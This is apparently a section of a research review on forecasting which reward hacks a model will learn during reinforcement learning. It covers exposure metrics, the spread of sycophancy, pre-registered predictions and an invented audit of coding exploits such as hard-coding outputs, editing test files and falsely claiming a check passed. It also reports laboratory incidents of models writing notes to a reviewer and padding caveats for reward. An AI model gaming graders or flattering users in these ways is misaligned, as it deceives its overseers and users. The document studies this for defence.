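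Chen and colleagues measured all the failures with multiple-choice questions. For reward hacking, one question describes a student who will judge advice by the number of references in it, and the misaligned option is to add references whether or not they are relevant. Choosing that option is different from cheating on a programming task. The difference mattered when the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from a real fine-tuning dataset. The resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of their behaviour in open-ended conversations showed little benefit.

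A model's activations before fine-tuning also contain some information about which questions will draw misaligned answers afterward. Zhang and colleagues recorded two Qwen models' activations on a set of test questions and used them to predict how harmful the answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions. However, to fit the predictor, they needed scores from models that had already been through the fine-tuning. The method could help a developer choose which questions to test after a similar run, but it doesn't show whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

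Researchers can also look for dispositions directly in a model's activations. A *persona vector* is a direction associated with a trait, and adding it to the activations strengthens that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions form early in pretraining, and that vectors taken from early checkpoints still strengthen the same traits after post-training. So a starting policy probably already contains something that later training could amplify, but steering a model along a direction doesn't show that training will move it the same way. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

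### From one subject to another

Sycophancy is the form of approval-seeking for which the forecasting evidence is strongest. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on examples of unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured the same behaviour on other subjects. The two rates followed a simple relationship,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

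where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). As an invented example, take an intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5 and a slope $\beta$ of 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then do so on about 31% of cookery questions, and a model at 84% on medical questions would reach 50%.

For sycophancy, the line was close to $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. A model that became sycophantic on 60% of legal questions would therefore be about as sycophantic on financial or medical ones. The models seem to have learned to flatter in general, whatever subject the examples covered.

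Mukherjee and colleagues tested the relationship by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy on new subjects and 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved a model along the same line, so these settings reduced the spread to other subjects mainly by weakening what the model learned about the training subject. Updating only the last three layers made unsafe behaviour spread less but made little difference to sycophancy.

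The method forecasts how far approval-seeking will spread, but not whether a model will acquire it, because the developer must first fine-tune the model and measure its behaviour on one subject. Every training example was sycophantic, whereas human ratings favour agreement much less consistently. A developer could still use the method during a training run by measuring sycophancy on one subject at an early checkpoint and estimating the rate on others. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so this depends on whether the line also holds under reinforcement learning.

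## Judging whether a forecast is good enough to act on

A developer has to decide whether to trust a forecast enough to repair a grader or delay a run. That depends on how often similar forecasts have come true, and on whether a method that takes less work would have given the same warning.

### Recording the prediction

The developer should record the forecast before training starts, because a forecaster who has seen the result can easily move the threshold for a takeover or count a related exploit as the predicted one. Lyu and colleagues recorded some of their predictions this way, including one that no exploit would take off in a particular run. The judge in that run accepted essentially only one of the 14 planted strings, a lone "{", and the starting policy rarely produced it. No exploit took off, as predicted. Correct predictions of no exploit matter because a forecaster could catch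 every exploit by warning about every run.

The record also has to define the outcome. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training from three starting conditions, all of which already produced some hacks. In one, the grader accepted more answers as training went on, while fewer of them were correct. In another, acceptance and correctness rose together throughout the recorded training. A prediction that "the model will produce hacks" would have been right about both, but "training will make the model less correct" would have been wrong about the second.

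When a behavior is measured can matter as much as how it is defined. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes seven attempts to make a small language model hack the reward in a word-guessing game. The flawed rewards gave too much credit for letters in the wrong place. In the later attempts, the model started collecting this credit during training but had stopped by the final checkpoint, so a forecast of hacking could have been right or wrong depending on when someone checked.

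The post reports a failed prediction that one of the changes would make hacking more likely. The model instead solved 68% of its games, up from 57.5%. The post also withdraws a result about a policy that first passed the test for hacking but failed it on replication. Readers need to see such failures to work out how often a method succeeds.

### Choosing the baselines

A forecast should beat the simplest alternatives: looking only at the grader's errors, looking only at the model's initial behaviour, or running the first part of the training to see what happens. Lyu and colleagues made the first two comparisons in several ways.

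| Test | Exposure | Grader error alone | Propensity alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct winners in the four runs with one exploit blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Starting checkpoints for which every winner was correct, out of 9 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| AUROC for whether any exploit takes off, 21 runs on hard problems | 0.981 | 0.944 | not given |

Exposure seems much better than grader error for predicting which exploit will win, but in the runs with a blocked exploit it was correct in only one more run than propensity. For the simpler question of whether any exploit will take off, the highest false-positive rate was nearly as good a predictor as the highest exposure.

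That last result probably makes the grader-only baseline look better than it is. The researchers had planted every exploit, so each policy produced all of them at least occasionally. Someone who audited only the judge would have raised a false alarm in each of the three control runs, which used the most vulnerable of the main judges but had no planted exploits.

Lyu and colleagues did not compare exposure with a pilot run, which would have been a strong alternative. In their six runs with two planted exploits, the first exploit always took off by step 60 of 300. A 70-step pilot, long enough for the second evaluation that their definition requires, would have identified the winner in all six runs with less than a quarter of the training. Measuring propensity took fewer responses, 4,000 to 8,000 per checkpoint compared with about 18,000 for the pilot. The difference is larger when an exploit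 spreads slowly. By their timing rule, an exploit with an exposure of 1.92 takes off at about step 145, so a 70-step pilot would miss it.

Deng and colleagues compared SimHack with a demanding baseline of five real runs, but their main comparison leaves out rules that need less compute. For example, a developer could assume that hacking will take over at the same step as in the reference runs, perhaps adjusted for the learning rate. It would be useful to know how much the simulator improves on that rule.

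A forecast also needs testing on cases that weren't used to build it, and those cases can be new in different ways. SimHack's test recipes were new and used a larger model, but the problems came from the same pool. Lyu and colleagues tested new judges with the same base policy. Neither result shows how well either method would work with a new policy in a new environment. The number of test cases matters too. With only eight recipes, SimHack's rank correlation of 0.85 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.97.

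### A complete audit with invented numbers

Suppose a developer plans to train the coding assistant for 400 steps, with 512 responses per step. The grader runs a test file and then has a language model review the program. The developer lists three exploits: hard-coding the expected outputs, editing the test file, and adding a comment that claims the program has passed an independent check.

The developer samples 20,000 responses from the starting checkpoint on the tasks planned for training. Of these, 80 hard-code outputs, 20 edit the test file and 400 make the false claim. The developer then submits 400 examples of each exploit to the grader, which accepts 280 of the hard-coded outputs, 380 of the test file edits and 20 of the false claims.

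| Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure (rewards per step) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-coding outputs | 0.4% | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Editing the test file | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Claiming an independent check | 2% | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Hard-coding has the highest exposure, although edited tests have the highest acceptance rate and false claims have the highest propensity. Ranking by either factor alone would therefore not put hard-coding first.

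The sample is large enough to support the first-place ranking. If responses are independent, the count of 80 is consistent with exposures from about 1.1 to 1.8, and the count of 20 with exposures from about 0.3 to 0.75. With only 2,000 responses, the expected counts would be 8 and 2, and the ranges would overlap heavily. Responses to the same task tend to resemble each other, so the developer should also check that the ranking stays the same when they resample whole tasks.

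The second and third places are too close to rank by exposure alone. But suppose the grader accepts 20% of all responses to these tasks. It accepts the false claim only 5% of the time, which is below that average, so GRPO should make that exploit rarer. It accepts edited tests far more often than average, so they are the more serious of the two.

The developer now records a prediction that hard-coding will be the first exploit to exceed 5% of responses at two consecutive evaluations, within 400 steps. Based on earlier runs in this environment, they give this a 60% probability. They give edited tests 10%, the false claim close to 0%, an unlisted exploit 5%, and no takeover 25%. The record lists the checkpoint, the grader version and the program that will detect each exploit. It also includes the two baseline predictions, so that the developer can check them against the result too.

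The developer could respond by changing the data or the grader. Removing cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data and repeating the fine-tuning might cut the propensity for hard-coding to 0.1%, which would lower its exposure to 0.36. Adding randomly generated inputs to the test file might cut the acceptance rate to 0.10, which would lower its exposure to 0.20. The grader repair is also better here because, with cleaner data alone, the grader would still accept 70% of hard-coded programs, and training would amplify the exploit whenever the policy found it again. After the repair, hard-coded programs would do worse than average, so training would discourage them. Cleaning the data makes more sense when nobody can repair the grader, as with many human ratings.

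After repairing the grader, the developer has to measure its acceptance rates again, because they may have changed. The policy hasn't changed, so the old propensities still apply. Suppose the acceptance rate for hard-coding falls to 0.10 and the share of all responses accepted falls from 20% to 18%. Hard-coding accounts for only about 0.24 of those two percentage points, so the developer must check whether the other newly rejected programs were wrong.

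Edited tests still have an exposure of 0.49 and are now the most likely exploit to spread. The developer makes the test file read-only, confirms that the grader no longer accepts edited tests, and records a second prediction that none of the three exploits will take over. If they had changed the fine-tuning data instead, they would have had to sample the new checkpoint and measure all three propensities again.

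If the run then goes well, this supports the second prediction but not the first, because hard-coding might never have spread even with the old grader. A developer who always acts on warnings therefore learns little about whether the warnings were right. One solution is to train a contained copy with the old grader, only to score the original forecast.

### How little a perfect record proves

Suppose a method names the right exploit in 12 independent trials out of 12. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $p^{12}$. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which that chance is 2.5%:

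$$p = 0.025^{1/12} \approx 0.74.$$

So a method that is wrong a quarter of the time could plausibly produce a perfect record of this length. With six successes in six trials, the lower bound on the success rate is about 54%. Raising that bound to 90% takes 36 straight successes. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, they got three successes out of four, which is compatible with a success rate between about 19% and 99%.

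The calculation assumes independent trials, but Lyu and colleagues' 12 correct forecasts were for runs that shared three starting checkpoints. Counting each checkpoint as one trial would reduce the lower bound from 74% to 29%. That is too low, because runs from the same checkpoint used different judges, so the right bound lies between the two. The 54% bound for the six runs with two planted exploits is also optimistic. Each of those runs had its own checkpoint, but they covered only three combinations of exploits and judge, each run twice.

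Shared checkpoints also weaken the comparison with the baselines. When results are counted by checkpoint, exposure's lead over grader error is still statistically significant ($p = 0.016$), but its lead over propensity narrowly misses significance ($p = 0.063$). There is good evidence that exposure works better than chance, but weaker evidence that a developer needs both factors.

### The cost of false alarms

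Most exploits on a developer's list will never spread, and this makes even an accurate method produce many false alarms. Suppose a list has 40 candidates, of which two will be exploited. A method with 90% sensitivity catches 1.8 of the two on average. If it also gives a false alarm for 10% of the other 38, that adds 3.8 warnings. The share of correct warnings is

$$\frac{1.8}{1.8 + 3.8} \approx 32\%,$$

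or about one in three. There is also a 19% chance that the method misses at least one of the two real exploits, assuming the misses are independent.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score this method, because a forecaster who never gave a warning would be useless but would still classify 95% of the candidates correctly, compared with 90% for this method. Reducing false alarms helps much more than raising sensitivity. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 83% of the warnings would be correct.

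Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems had a similar proportion of real threats. The 21 runs with planted exploits gave 294 combinations of run and exploit, and the exploit took off in 14 of them. Warning at every exposure of 1.92 or more would have caught all 14 and given ten false alarms, so 58% of the warnings would have been correct. A developer should probably expect worse, since the cut-off came from many of these runs. But nine of the ten false alarms concerned exploits that lost to one with a higher exposure in the same run, and some of them might have spread if a developer had blocked only the winner.

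Whether one correct warning in three is good enough depends on how the developer responds to each warning. If each repair takes a day and an exploited run wastes ten, responding to all 5.6 warnings takes 5.6 days and saves about 18, provided the repairs work. If the developer instead paused a run for two weeks after each warning, the pauses would take far more time than they saved.

People may also stop taking the warnings seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

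### What laboratories report

Anthropic's flags came from an automated review of all its training environments, before and during runs. This is closest to the baseline that uses only the grader, because it identifies environments where cheating could be rewarded but doesn't estimate whether a particular policy will find the cheat. During a freeze that began in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

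Other evidence in the same post comes from observing training rather than forecasting it. In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company could return to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits. The post doesn't report any forecast, made before the run, that the model would learn them.

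Anthropic's tests of finished models come later still. After its cybersecurity incidents, the company added to its pre-release tests a misconfigured security exercise with no legitimate solution, to see whether a model would go outside the permitted scope. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That estimate is a judgement about overall danger, so a developer can't score it against the exploits learned in a single run.

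OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation, "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes recommendations to clean training datasets, tune graders to penalize exploits, and set thresholds that would block a run.

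Some items in the guidelines could include forecasts. The summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists analysis of earlier runs, backtesting and pre-mortems, in which people assume that a project has failed and explain why. If OpenAI's staff named the exploit they expected, gave it a probability and checked the result, they would have the kind of record this section recommends. OpenAI presents the guidelines as early practices that it expects to change, so they aren't evidence that anyone has kept such a record.

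The company has also used something like a pilot run. In August 2026, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its stated aims were to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. These checks may prevent harm whether or not anyone can predict which exploit a model will learn, but they don't measure how accurate such predictions are.

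Anthropic already has some of the data for such a measurement. For a separate experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found hackable. Counting how many of the environments flagged in advance were later exploited would show how often the warnings were right. A laboratory could publish that count, along with the number of exploited environments it had failed to flag, without describing the exploits.
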